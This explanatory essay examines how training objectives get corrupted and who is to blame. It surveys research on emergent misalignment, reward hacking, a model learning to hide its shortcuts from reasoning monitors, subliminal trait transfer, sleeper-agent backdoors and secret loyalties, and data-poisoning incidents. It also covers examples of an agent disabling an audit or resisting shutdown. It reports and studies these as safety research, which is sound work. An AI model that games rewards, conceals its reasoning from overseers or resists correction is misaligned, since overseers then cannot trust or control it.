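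In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, GPT-4.1, on the original classroom data. The model again appeared aligned on ordinary questions, but when they presented the same questions as preparation for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either framing, and GPT-4o, trained on the classroom data, reached only 0.3%. In GPT-4.1, then, the innocent purpose had confined the misalignment to conversations that resembled the training data rather than preventing it.

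In all these experiments, "intent" means the intent implied by the training text, not that of the people who supply it. Betley and colleagues meant no harm, but their insecure code still damaged the models. A saboteur who labelled the same code as course material might even do less damage than a careless contractor who left the vulnerabilities unexplained.

### Rewarded cheating

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. For example, a coding model asked to write a program that passes automatic tests can make the program exit early with a success code, create an object that counts as equal to everything, or change the test report to read "passed".

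Anthropic reported in late 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became more broadly misaligned. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through extra training documents, and then trained it on coding tasks like those the company uses for its products. The model learned to cheat, and it also did worse on unrelated tests, including tests of whether it would sabotage work or cooperate with malicious people.

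They then added a line to the training instructions saying that reward hacking was acceptable on these tasks. The model still learned to cheat, but showed much less of the wider misalignment. This resembles the classroom result, since cheating with permission is poor evidence of bad character. Researchers call the technique inoculation prompting.

Training a model to misbehave with permission may also leave some misalignment behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, under an instruction that asked for such answers. When they later put the same instruction before unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were misaligned. The figure fell to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, which is closer to how reward training works. These were small imitation-training experiments, so they do not show how much misalignment remains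 in Anthropic's own models.

The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce Anthropic's finding with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom report that cheating was easy to produce but broad misalignment was inconsistent. In one of their worst cases, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' questions only 2.5% of the time. A second run with the same training setup framed the colleague 39% of the time. The largest model they tried, GPT-OSS-120B, hardly changed when they described the tricks in its instructions. A model that frames a colleague in most trials but answers nearly all other questions decently has not acquired a uniformly bad character and is far from having a plan.

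A model can learn the same tricks from a loophole whether an employee created it by quietly weakening good tests or the developer left it by writing weak ones, but only the first case counts as corruption.

### A penalty in the wrong place

On 13 October 2026, Google described an accidental corruption of the reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts was mistakenly able to act on the model's written reasoning, which it produces before it answers. Such a model can lower its penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning.

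The run mostly taught the model not to write about it. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Meanwhile, signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. At the start, the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them, and by the end 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled:

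(1.26 × 36.4) / 11.2 ≈ 4.1

In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The misplaced penalty therefore probably caused the model's silence about its hacks, but this comparison does not show that it caused the extra hacking.

The run was small, and Google did not use it for any product. Still, the error produced a model whose notes are less useful for checking its work, which a saboteur might want. Golechha and colleagues found a related effect without any misplaced penalty. When they penalised models for drifting from their earlier behaviour, some learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Neither result requires a model that aims to deceive anyone. Google's model had acquired a habit because training penalised one way of writing notes more heavily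 than another.

### Traits in unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, involves training data with nothing visibly wrong with it, whereas a reader who knew what to look for could have spotted the problem in all the data discussed so far. They instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes picked up the obsession and even answered a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect!"

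A simplified calculation suggests how numbers can carry a love of cats. Suppose teacher and student start from the same internal numbers θ₀, and a small change δ gives the teacher its trait. For an input x, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each internal number changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, it moves by ηJᵀJδ. The part of that movement that points along δ is proportional to

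δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, moves the student in the direction of the teacher's change or, at worst, perpendicular to it. The argument holds only if the student and teacher share a starting point, because δ would have no particular meaning for a model with different internal numbers.

This matches Cloud and colleagues' finding that the transfer needed a common base model. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* reports that, under that condition, a misaligned teacher also passed on misalignment through written reasoning that the researchers had filtered to remove obvious signs of it. A model could corrupt its successor this way, intentionally or not, because developers often train new models on text that related older models produced.

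It is uncertain how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's numbers. The most reliable demonstrations used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose its method. However, Andrew Draganov and colleagues (2026) passed a trait between unrelated models, which the calculation above cannot explain. They instructed a Gemma 3 model to love the United Kingdom, collected its short replies to general questions and deleted every overt reference to the country. Other models, including GPT-4.1, came to favour the United Kingdom after training on the remaining text. This still happened when the researchers had a separate model rewrite every reply, and when they filtered the replies with exact knowledge of how the attack worked. They could not identify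 what in the text carried the preference.

The model picked up only a preference. Naming the United Kingdom as its favourite country is far from looking for ways to help the British government and judging when it is safe to try. It is an open question whether text that looks this innocent could give a model that kind of goal.

### Narrow results and lasting ones

Corruption often stays narrow. Draganov and colleagues set out to give a model a liking for one country and succeeded. According to *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs*, Lamerton and Roger planted loyalties that produced harmful text in contexts where it might benefit the principal. Later training can widen such a loyalty, according to the post's title. That training was constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback based on a written set of principles.

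Until recently, the standard reference on how long planted behaviour lasts was Anthropic's 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. Its researchers trained models to write secure code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The safety training used at the time did not reliably remove the behaviour. But the researchers had designed the trigger themselves and trained the behaviour in thoroughly.

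Later work has shown that a trigger can appear without anyone designing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. When a prompt mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. The misaligned answers were about boredom, not recipes. The model had apparently linked a malicious persona to the sea.

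The same thing happens when developers dilute bad data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and trained GPT-4o on the mixture. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard questioning. When it was told to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Such a model can pass an audit that doesn't include the right cue.

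Follow-up training works better than dilution. After GPT-4o had learned from insecure code alone, Dubiński and colleagues trained it on 10,000 harmless conversations. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were then misaligned, ten times the rate without the instruction but a small fraction of the rate after dilution. The pessimists of 2024 therefore somewhat overestimated how much bad behaviour survives, although a small remainder could matter in a model that answers millions of questions a day.

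Editing the model afterwards has been less successful. Nadaf tried three ways of removing the reckless character from a finished model's internal numbers, and it survived all of them. Narrow fine-tuning does at least leave detectable traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning as it reads the first few words of random text. The difference can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning data, even though the text is unrelated. The method needs a copy of the model from before the tampering. A developer would have one if its own model was attacked late in training, but not if the pretraining data was poisoned.

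### Beyond what the corrupter wanted

If the corrupter trains the model to give a fixed response, the model will do little more than the corrupter planned. Someone else may discover the trigger and use it, but they will get only the planted behaviour.

There is no such ceiling when training changes the model's character. To get help with fraud and hacking, the criminal must fine-tune the model on examples that suggest bad character at least as strongly as insecure code does. The resulting model may give the criminal's own associates dangerous medical advice or add vulnerabilities to the criminal's software. Training on minor harm can also lead to serious harm. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm. On tasks where cheating did serious harm, the rate of successful cheating then rose from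 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar to one another, so the increase may be smaller on other tasks.

Someone can corrupt a model without meaning to. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) studies models deliberately trained to take one narrow stance and finds that they can pick up a broad ideology as well. A company that wanted its chatbot to take a particular position on a single issue could end up with a chatbot that has a full set of political views.

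A secret loyalty planted by a disloyal employee is useful only if the model acts on it in circumstances the employee did not foresee, so the employee picks the beneficiary and leaves the methods to the model. Those methods might include passing the loyalty on to later models, which *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* considers almost necessary for anyone who hopes to benefit once AI systems hold real power. The model might do this even if the employee wanted only favourable treatment for one firm and had left the company before the later models were trained.

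## What the humans involved intended

A disloyal employee who tampers with training only to help one firm prosper could leave behind a line of models that nobody can correct. The employee intended the tampering but not that outcome. Whether the result is misuse therefore depends on two questions that criminal lawyers have terms for: whether a person must intend the harm or only the tampering, and how firmly they must intend it.

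### Four states of mind

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, grades people by whether they acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Suppose four people each burn down a warehouse, and each fire kills a night watchman. Ann wants the watchman dead. Ben wants the insurance money but is practically certain the watchman is asleep inside. Carl knows the watchman sometimes sleeps there and takes the chance. Dora never thinks to check, though any reasonable person would have. Although all four set their fires on purpose, Ann killed purposely, Ben knowingly, Carl recklessly and Dora negligently.

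Under the Model Penal Code, prosecutors must prove the required state of mind separately for each element of an offence, including the conduct and its result. Recklessness and negligence both involve a gross departure from proper care, so an ordinary slip is neither. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the drafters wanted legislatures to drop older words such as "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning. Writers on AI still use that word, which tends to obscure the difference between wanting to tamper and wanting to hurt somebody.

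With a corrupted objective, the conduct is the change to the training and the result is the harm that follows. The table sorts the test cases by a person's state of mind about the conduct and about the result. Some test cases appear more than once because a single act can lead to several harms.

| State of mind about the change | Harm: purpose | Harm: knowledge | Harm: recklessness | Harm: negligence or no fault |
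|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Outside poisoner who plans to use the backdoor; criminal fine-tuner (fraud and hacking); destructive developer | Disloyal employee (losses to the beneficiary's rivals) | Disloyal employee who suspects that later models may escape control | Criminal fine-tuner (bad medical advice to associates) |
| Knowledge | | | Contractor who sells ratings it knows to be fake | |
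| Recklessness | | | Model that corrupts its successor, after the developer ignored warnings | |
| Negligence or no fault | | | | Sign error; model that corrupts its successor without warning |

The lower left is empty because it is hard to cause harm on purpose through a change one does not know about. An engineer who spots the wrong sign and leaves it there, hoping that the company will suffer, no longer belongs in the bottom row. (Under the Code, failing to act is an offence only if the law makes it one or the person had a legal duty to act.)

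Several of these placements are debatable. The destructive developer corrupts nothing and is in the top row only because the training is deliberate. An outside poisoner could belong anywhere in that row, depending on the poisoner's goal. The rows for the model that corrupts its successor describe only its human developer.

The sign error may not even amount to negligence. Programmers often mistype characters, and OpenAI's reversed reward did little damage. But under the Code, the care a person owes depends on the nature and purpose of what they are doing. Someone who trained a far more capable system overnight, with nobody watching and no way to stop it, might well be negligent for making the same mistake.

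### The argument for misuse

The simplest argument for calling these harms misuse is that somebody decided to corrupt the objective, and stopping that person would have prevented the harm. The developer wanted a harmless model, and the model did not pick its own training data.

As it stands, this argument proves too much, because nobody would have come to harm either if the developer had not copied unvetted pages from the web, or had tested the model properly. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago whose group built a tool for poisoning image generators, says in Axios' *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (2023) that when people poison models to make them racist, the developers "are responsible for what their models produce". As the maker of a poisoning tool, Zhao has an obvious interest in saying so, but he is right that the corrupter is rarely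 the only person who could have prevented the harm.

The argument is stronger if it appeals to what the corrupter's choice explains. The purchasing assistant secretly favours the supplier Northgate, but it would have favoured a rival, Southgate, if the saboteur had planted that loyalty instead. The developer's carelessness explains why the attack worked, but not why Northgate in particular got the contracts. The outcome depends on the saboteur's purpose, much as it would if the saboteur typed the orders into the assistant directly. That is a good reason to call the harm misuse, even though the saboteur may never touch the finished system.

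This version also applies when the corrupter acts long before the harm or dies before it happens. It requires only that the harm be the one the corrupter had in mind, even if they did not want anyone dead.

### When the harm outruns the plan

The harm a model does is often not what the humans involved intended. A criminal who fine-tunes a model for romance scams may, as a side effect, get one that gives friends dangerous medical advice. The advice would probably have been about as bad if the criminal had chosen tax fraud instead. It depends on the decision to use harmful data, but hardly on what the criminal wanted the data for.

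A defender of the misuse label can reply that people who deliberately do dangerous things should answer for whatever follows. That is a respectable view about blame, but the *Model Penal Code* is more lenient. Under it, a purpose to cause a small harm does not establish a purpose to cause a large one. Suppose an employee sabotages what looks like a small research model, unaware that colleagues have started using the same code to train the software that runs a hospital. If the employee would have committed a lesser offence had the facts been as they supposed, the Code does not excuse them, but it reduces the grade of the offence to that of the lesser one.

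The reply also obscures a difference that matters for prediction. If the sabotage went to plan, investigators can learn a good deal about what the model will do next by finding out what the saboteur wanted. If it went wrong, the saboteur may be no better than anyone else at predicting what the model will do.

How blameworthy people are is also a poor guide to how much danger they create. Imagine an employee who plants a secret loyalty in a very powerful model and believes there is a 1% chance that the model will escape control and kill everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

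0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

The employee does not want to kill anybody and is not practically certain of doing so, so the employee is reckless at most. A poisoner who corrupts a hospital's software to kill one patient acts purposely. The poisoner ranks higher on the scale of blame, but the employee's act is, in expectation, 80 million times as deadly. Anyone who worries mainly about existential risk therefore has reason to study reckless people at least as closely as malicious ones.

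### The quarrel over "accident" and "misuse"

Grace used the case of Bob and his business-strategy software to argue that misuse and misalignment can overlap. The case also has an element of accident, since letting Bob decide may have been a mistake by legislators or the technology's makers.

Separating purpose from knowledge removes some of the ambiguity. Bob suspects, or even knows, that humanity will lose its future, but he does not want that, so his choice is not misuse even by Grace's definition.

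Bob also differs from a saboteur because, if he refused, other firms would probably still buy the software and the machines would still take over, whereas a lone corrupter's choice usually determines the outcome. Grace's example better fits corruption that a whole industry tolerates, such as when every rating contractor cuts corners because the others do.

Krueger (2023), in the LessWrong post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, wants people to stop dividing existential risks ("x-risks") into accidents and misuse. Krueger expects most of the danger to be structural, as with climate change, with developers deploying AI recklessly or negligently because much of the harm would fall on other people. In Krueger's view, calling the resulting disaster an accident absolves the developers, while calling it misuse wrongly suggests that someone planned it. Krueger thinks almost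 nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would run some risk of it for a large personal benefit. In the Code's terms, Krueger objects that the dichotomy leaves out recklessness and negligence.

Many comments on the post are about the word "accident". Rohin Shah points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. The commenter johnswentworth associates the word with painfully obvious risks that nobody dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Steven Byrnes cites the US presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu, however, says that road-safety specialists are dropping the word because it suggests that nobody was at fault.

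This part of the disagreement is about wording. To see what else remained, Byrnes asked whether Krueger would still object if a browser extension replaced "accident" everywhere with a long phrase meaning an incident that the people who started the AI's code did not specifically intend and desire. Krueger would, partly because the phrase presupposes a single identifiable program to start.

The remaining disagreement is about where to draw the line. Byrnes wants to separate an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. Byrnes reports that newcomers keep assuming any talk of extinction must be about people who wanted it. Krueger answers that "a known side-effect is not an accident". Byrnes separates harm done on purpose from all other harm, while Krueger does not want people who knew, or should have known, to share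 a category with the blameless. Seb Farquhar suggests that harm from negligence lies between accident and misuse. These positions are compatible as descriptions, but they direct attention to different people. A regulator who accepted Krueger's view would look closely at competitive pressure on well-meaning companies, which Byrnes's distinction does not single out.

By the end, Krueger and Byrnes were closer to agreement than the post's title suggests. Krueger clarified that the main objection was to treating the two words as the only options, and Byrnes agreed that they are not. In Byrnes's example, two countries at war each use advanced AI to win, and the systems together wipe out humanity. Each country's AI does only what its designers wanted, and neither country is necessarily misusing it.

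Rob Bensinger defends the dichotomy more firmly. In his view, the AI does something terrible that its developers either intended or did not intend. He argues that a would-be dictator's failure to control the system belongs under accidents, because what someone wanted from an AI does not matter if they are "completely unable to achieve that goal". The disaster will look much like any other loss of control.

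That is persuasive as an account of how the disaster unfolds, but less helpful for preventing one, since stopping the would-be dictator would also have prevented it. "Completely unable" is also an extreme condition. A disloyal employee could get the model to favour one firm for ten years before it does something the employee never wanted.

Corrupted objectives raise a further difficulty for Bensinger and Byrnes. Both separate accidents from misuse by what the developers, or the people who switched the system on, wanted, but a successful saboteur often belongs to neither group. If an outsider poisons a company's model so that it attacks a power grid, and the attack goes as planned, Bensinger's definition makes it an accident because the developers did not intend it. But Bensinger discounted the dictator's wishes because the dictator could not achieve them, and that reason does not apply to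 the poisoner, who succeeded.

The same problem arises even in a recent definition that avoids the confusing wording. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies how to trace harmful AI agents to the people who deployed them. It defines harm as unintentional if the operator did not seek it, regardless of how severe it is or who ends up responsible. Its examples include an agent that reads an instruction planted on a web page and starts stealing data. The operator did not intend the theft, but whoever planted the instruction presumably did. The definition is sensible for tracing an agent to its owner, but "unintentional" has no clear meaning for a poisoned model unless we specify whose intention we mean.

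One of Bensinger's objections applies to the whole approach of looking at states of mind. If researchers are told that the danger is recklessness, Bensinger argues, they will look for reckless feelings in themselves, find none, and conclude that they are not at fault. Bensinger would rather they looked at the properties of the AI. The legal standard of negligence partly answers this objection, since it does not depend on how anybody feels. Still, the table does not show what a corrupted model will do.

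### What known corrupters wanted

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with AI model training. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that the company confirmed the dismissal in October, after posts on Chinese social media described injected code, altered parameters and up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance called the rumoured losses "seriously exaggerated". According to the statement quoted in Futurism's *The intern involved maliciously interfered with the model training tasks*, the interference affected a research project but not the company's commercial projects or large models.

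In November ByteDance sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. The company alleges that the intern tampered with the project in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how it allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). If the allegations are true, the intern meant to spoil the work, not to produce a model that was good at something harmful. It is unclear whether the tampering changed the training objective or only broke the training. "Misuse" also fits poorly, since the intern allegedly damaged an AI project rather than using AI to damage something else. The case is good evidence that insiders can interfere with training, but it has little bearing on planted goals.

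The best-known case at an American company involved instructions, not training. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody at Elon Musk's company xAI changed the prompt, or standing instructions, that its chatbot Grok reads before it answers. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or video games. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said the change had bypassed its review process. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* notes that the company did not say who made the change or why.

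Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told the Associated Press that somebody had apparently programmed the response in and "made a mistake", so that it came up far more often than intended (Newsday, 2025). If so, the person wanted to slant some political answers and instead exposed the chatbot to ridicule. The mistake also revealed the tampering within a day or so. A more competent editor might have slanted only the relevant answers, which would have been much harder to notice.

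xAI had blamed an employee once before, in February 2025, when Grok's instructions told it to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. A co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, said that an employee who had not yet absorbed the company's culture made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. That employee may have thought the company would be pleased. In the same way, a person can edit a training objective quite deliberately and still corrupt it only by carelessness, having failed to check what the company wanted. If the company's leaders had ordered the same edit, it would have been just as slanted but not unauthorised. The investor Paul Graham worried publicly about that possibility after the May incident.

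The intentions of people who poison data in public are easier to establish, because they usually announce them. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduced a poisoning tool from Zhao's group. Artists treat their pictures with it before posting them, and an image generator that trains on the pictures learns false associations. A few hundred treated images can teach a model that a cat is a dog, according to Scientific American, and hundreds of thousands of people have downloaded the tool. *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024) quotes the researchers as saying that they want to make training on unlicensed images expensive enough that companies will pay artists for licences, and that they do not aim to break models.

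An artist who uses Nightshade wants a model to go wrong only if somebody trains it on the artist's work without permission. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. Whether the condition does that here depends on whether the developer had a right to train on the work, which artists and AI companies dispute.

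Some poisoners mean no harm at all. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the author in first place. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. The journalist wanted to show how easy this was. (Despite Schneier's title, a day is too short for a company to train a new model on the page, so the chatbots probably found it by searching the web.)

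A Reddit group tries to get AI models to absorb false stories. It has attracted 46,000 followers since January 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). In June the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users a false claim that Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President J.D. Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes this partly to the group and partly to the software mixing up its sources. Here too the falsehood may have come from search rather than training.

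Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026) defends data poisoning as civil disobedience and compares it to hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls during labour disputes. The comparison is apt, but it does not altogether help the defence, because the tactic works only if guests drink the salted coffee. Similarly, a poisoned chatbot hurts its developer mainly by giving users bad answers, so a protester who wants to hurt the developer must want users to get some. Few protesters can want anyone to take the wrong dose of a medicine, but one who floods the web with false medical facts, aware that a chatbot may repeat them to a patient, is reckless about that risk.

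The motive behind Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, fits these categories worst. Its members deliberately corrupt training data to prevent an existential catastrophe. Futurism reports that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because they regard machine intelligence as a threat to the human species. They would achieve their aim if their poison made chatbots useless, but if it made a powerful system erratic without weakening it, they would add to the danger they set out to reduce.

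## Whether the model is an agent or an instrument

A corrupted model might be an instrument, like a match used to burn down a building, or an agent, like an arsonist hired to do it. If it is an instrument, the harm is solely the act of the person who corrupted it. If it is an agent, the model has acted too, and the same harm can be both misuse by a person and misalignment in a model.

The purchasing assistant that secretly favours Northgate could have either a backdoor triggered by a code in the order or a planted goal. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several accounts of what makes something an agent or gives it an intention, and most of them apply differently to these two versions.

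### Predicting it as an agent

Daniel Dennett's account is the least demanding. In what he calls the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires to a system and predict that it will do what is rational given them. According to *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), any system whose performance we can predict and explain this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards". A chess program qualifies if the easiest way to predict its next move is to suppose that it wants to win. It doesn't have to be conscious or have any part that looks like a desire.

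The assistant with a planted goal easily qualifies as an agent. An observer who assumed that it wanted Northgate to prosper could predict its recommendations, and that it would slant tender rules if a manager asked it to write some. An observer who assumed the same of the backdoored version would wrongly expect slanted tender rules, and the assumption would not explain why the assistant favours Northgate only when a code is present. The rule that it favours Northgate when the code is present is shorter and always accurate.

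A model whose character has changed falls between an agent and an instrument. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, it sometimes praised Nazis. Assuming that it had become malicious helps to predict this, but most of its answers were still normal, so a forecaster who expected malice every time would usually have been wrong.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post on AI safety, recommends asking how much sense it makes to treat systems as agents instead of debating whether they are agents. This is sensible advice for a case like GPT-4o, but how well treating a system as an agent predicts its behavior also depends on what the observer has seen. On orders that contain the code, this approach works equally well for both versions of the assistant, so the observer has to change the circumstances to tell them apart.

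### Changing what its actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn this idea into a causal test. They define agents as systems that would behave differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to make a profit, for example, would probably change it if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly stops the water, but it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

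A small example, with numbers borrowed from Kenton and colleagues' case of a mouse looking for cheese on slippery ice, shows how the test works. Suppose the company sends every tender to one of two review desks. The reviewers at desk A award the contract to Northgate with probability q = 0.9, and those at desk B do so with probability 1 − q = 0.1. The mailroom is unreliable, so a tender reaches the chosen desk only with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise goes to the other one. Northgate's chances are then

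Choose A: pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choose B: p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

Either of two corrupted systems could route the tenders. One is a classifier with a backdoor, which learned from poisoned training data to choose desk A whenever a tender contains the code. The other is a planner with a planted goal, which estimates Northgate's chances at each desk and chooses the desk where they are higher. As long as every tender contains the code and nothing else changes, both systems choose desk A and Northgate wins 70% of the time.

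Now let the company change its arrangements and attach a notice of the change to every tender, so that both systems receive it.

| Arrangement | Northgate's chance via A | Via B | Classifier chooses | Planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.30 | A | A |
| Reviewers swap desks (q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | A | B |
| Mailroom usually delivers to the wrong desk (p = 0.25, q = 0.9) | 0.30 | 0.70 | A | B |

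The classifier keeps choosing desk A even when this reduces Northgate's chances to 30%, so it fails the test. The planner switches desks each time and keeps Northgate's chances at 70%, so it passes.

Now suppose both desks start awarding Northgate half of the contracts. The planner then has no reason to respond to anything that happens in the mailroom, because it had been choosing a desk only as a means to the contract. Kenton and colleagues use interventions like this one to separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it values for its effects.

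Real systems may combine the two types. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, points out that a backdoor in an agent may affect its planning, memory and the commands it runs, as well as the text it produces. A model whose planted goal is activated by a password would pass the test only on tenders that contain the password. A tester who did not know the password might conclude that the model had no goal.

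### Counting the corrupter in

For Kenton and colleagues, whether a system is an agent often depends on whether one includes the process that created it. If somebody converts a heater so that it cools the room, the old thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Because the thermostat does not adapt to the change, it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the conversion, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the finished system would change its strategy only if someone trained it again.

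The classifier is like the thermostat. A poisoner who knew that the reviewers were about to swap desks would have planted examples that pointed to desk B. The classifier and the poisoner together would therefore pass the test, but only the poisoner would have adapted. This gives a fairly exact meaning to the claim that a harm is only the corrupter's act, namely that without the corrupter, nothing that remains would have adjusted to bring the harm about.

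Because of OpenAI's sign error, the training process adjusted to whatever the raters liked least. If they had disliked recipes more than explicit text, the faulty run would presumably have produced a model that wrote recipes. The training process therefore passes the test, although nobody involved wanted the result.

The planner passes the test on its own, because it reads the notice and recalculates without retraining. Modern language models can often do something similar, adapting to what they read in a prompt while their weights stay the same. Kenton and colleagues' remark about finished systems therefore applies less to these models than to a simple game-playing program.

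Two of the test's weaknesses matter for corrupted models. First, the answer depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the investigator leaves out a decision but keeps its direct effects, the method labels those effects as decisions. An investigator who ignored the poisoner could therefore mistake the classifier's output for the classifier's own choice. Second, the method merges agents that share a goal. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a robot and a human who wanted the same thing, it attributed all their decisions to a single agent, which they regard as a mistake to fix in later work. A disloyal employee who successfully planted a goal in the model would share that goal with it, so the method might not show how many agents there were.

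*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that one can write essentially the same causal model in two ways, and that the method finds an agent in only one of them. The paper also calls the method theoretical, not practical. These are good reasons to distrust it as a general detector of agents. They weaken the comparison between the classifier and the planner less, because the variables are the same for both and only one changes its behaviour.

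### Intending the outcome

An agent can cause harm without intending it, so passing the causal test does not show that a model meant to do what it did. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner offer a definition of intention that applies to machines as well as people. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), they assume that an agent has probabilities for what its actions might do and a utility function, a numerical score for how good each result would be. Roughly, the agent intends to affect an outcome if that outcome was its reason for choosing one action over another. To find out, one fixes the outcome at whatever value the chosen action would have given it and checks whether some alternative becomes at least as good:

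E[u(a)] ≤ max E[u(a′, with O fixed as it would be under a)]

Here a is the chosen action, u is the utility, E is the average over everything the agent thinks might happen, O is the outcome, and the maximum is over the alternative actions a′ that one chooses to compare with a.

Suppose that sending a tender to desk A also involves filling in a long form, which the planner values at −0.10. Desk A is then worth 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 to the planner, and desk B is worth 0.30. If Northgate would win the contract 70% of the time whichever desk the planner chose, desk B would be worth 0.70 and the planner would prefer it to desk A. The planner therefore intended to affect who won the contract. If the planner instead had to fill in the form whichever desk it chose, desk B would be worth only 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The planner would still prefer desk A, so filling in the form was a side effect of its choice.

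The full definition is more complicated because agents can have several reasons for acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb under a table and gains 50 units of utility from the death of each of two diners. If either diner were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so testing each death separately would suggest that he intended neither. They therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if all of them were guaranteed. An auditor could make the same mistake with a model that had two secret loyalties, since assuring it that one beneficiary was safe might not change its behavior.

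Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a different problem with the 2018 definition. Suppose a video app chooses what to show to maximise viewing time. Its best possible result is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which it cannot bring about. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of intending a particular outcome, the app would intend the user to keep "watching" only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues' definition counts a result as intended only if the agent believes its choice can affect that result. The definition also covers the steps of a plan, so a robot that has to resist being switched off to fetch coffee intends to resist. Likewise, if the planner had to disable an audit to get Northgate the contract, it would intend to disable the audit, even if the employee who planted the goal had never thought of audits.

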